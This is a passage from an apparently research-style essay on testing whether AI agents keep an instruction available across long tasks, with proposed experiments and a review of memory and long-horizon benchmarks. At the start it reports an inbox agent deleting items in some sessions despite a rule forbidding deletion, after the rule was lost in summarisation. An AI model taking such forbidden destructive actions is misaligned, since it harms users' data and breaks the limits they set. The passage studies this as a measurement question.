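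We can roughly make this calculation with real data from the inbox agent. After compaction, it deleted nothing in 70% of sessions overall, in 87% when the researchers restated the rule, and in 63% of those where the summary had lost the rule. If we use 63% as the success rate without the rule, the original instruction raised the rate by 7 percentage points, about 30% of the 24-point gain from restating the rule. This is close to the 25% of summaries that kept the rule, so most of the loss probably occurred when the model wrote the summary. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign which summaries lost the rule, so the 63% is only a substitute for a proper control condition.

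### Varying which process needs the fact

An agent could do well in all of these experiments with a fixed connection from the rule to the process that edits files. Its success would show that it uses information across a long horizon, but not that the information is globally available. To test premise 3, researchers have to vary which process needs the rule while keeping the rule, its wording and the delay the same.

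In the migration task, the agent might need the rule when it compares designs, fixes a test, reviews a colleague's patch or hands the migration command to a second agent. Researchers should pick one of these activities at random after the agent has received the rule, so that the agent can't store the rule where it will be needed. They should also test each activity without the rule and with a reminder of it, because comparing designs may be harder than fixing a test even with the rule in view.

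Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one agent obtains 90% of the possible gain when it fixes tests, 85% when it reviews patches, 15% when it hands over the command and 10% when it compares designs. Another agent obtains 50% in all four cases. Both average 50%, so a single overall score would hide the difference between them. The rule reliably reaches two of the first agent's processes and hardly reaches the others, while in the second agent it reaches all four, but unreliably.

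At least one of the processes that use the information should be new to the system. Otherwise, training could have created a dedicated pathway to each process, like the one that lets a language model use its character count to decide where to break lines. The closest published experiment is probably the J-space swap that changed a model's answers about several properties of France at once, but it tested different uses of a fact within a short prompt rather than across a long task.

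An agent might pass this test without holding the rule in working memory, by retrieving it from a store that every process can search. Researchers could check for this by disabling the search tool. To test whether planning needs global availability, they would also have to restrict the rule to some processes and see whether the agent's plans get worse, even when it can use other routes such as messages or notes.

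### What current benchmarks establish

Most recent agent benchmarks involve short runs without long-term interaction, as Huang and colleagues point out. Several others test memory or long tasks, but they measure quite different abilities.

RULER, which Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a model can find facts in long synthetic texts, trace chains of variables and count frequent words. NoLiMa makes finding a fact harder by removing most of the shared wording between the question and the relevant sentence. For example, the text might say that a character is next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be who has been to Dresden. NoLiMa's task is closer to connecting a failing test with a rule that doesn't mention it, but the question still indicates that something in the text is relevant.

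LongMemEval tests chat assistants on long histories of conversations with a user. Some questions require combining information from several sessions or noticing that a fact has changed, and others can't be answered from the history, in which case the assistant should say so. In MemoryAgentBench, the system receives information in pieces and has to store it as it arrives. It is tested on retrieval, learning from examples, understanding long texts, and replacing outdated facts. Both benchmarks mostly score answers to questions, so a system could do well on them even if it had the machine equivalent of goal neglect, where it can recall an instruction but fails to act on it.

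POPGym and MIKASA score an agent's actions. POPGym is a collection of small games and control problems that hide part of the state from the agent. MIKASA includes simulated robot tasks, such as picking out a cube whose colour matches one the agent saw earlier. In tasks like this, success above chance is good evidence that information from an earlier observation affected a later action. But the tasks in both benchmarks are much simpler than the open-ended work that premise 3 is about, and their designers know exactly what the agent has to remember.

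In Vending-Bench, a model manages a simulated vending-machine business over a long period, ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who introduced it in 2025, found no clear correlation between when models broke down and when their context windows filled up. This is evidence that the breakdowns weren't simply caused by a lack of space, but the models may still have failed to use information that was in the window. The final amount of money depends on so many decisions that it can't show which facts the model used.

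| Benchmark | What a high score establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| RULER | The model can find and combine items in a long text when asked | Whether it would use them without a question |
| NoLiMa | The model can find a fact without matching words | Whether it would notice the fact's relevance without a question |
| LongMemEval | A chat assistant can answer questions about past sessions | Whether the same facts guide its actions |
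| MemoryAgentBench | A system can store incoming information and later retrieve or update it | Whether the information shapes a long plan |
| POPGym, MIKASA | Past observations affect later actions, if the agent beats one without memory | Whether this extends to open-ended work |
| Vending-Bench | The whole system can keep a simulated business going | Which facts it used, and whether they came from memory or the current display |
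| METR's time horizons | The system can complete tasks that take skilled people a given time | How much the tasks depended on early information |

None of the tests in this table measures global availability directly. Their designers vary the length of the text, the type of question or the kind of task, but they don't keep one fact fixed and change which process needs it. MemoryAgentBench might be the easiest to adapt, because it already separates when a system stores a fact from when it needs it. Researchers could keep the stored material and vary whether the system has to answer a question, choose an action, review another agent's work or brief a new agent that has seen none of the history.
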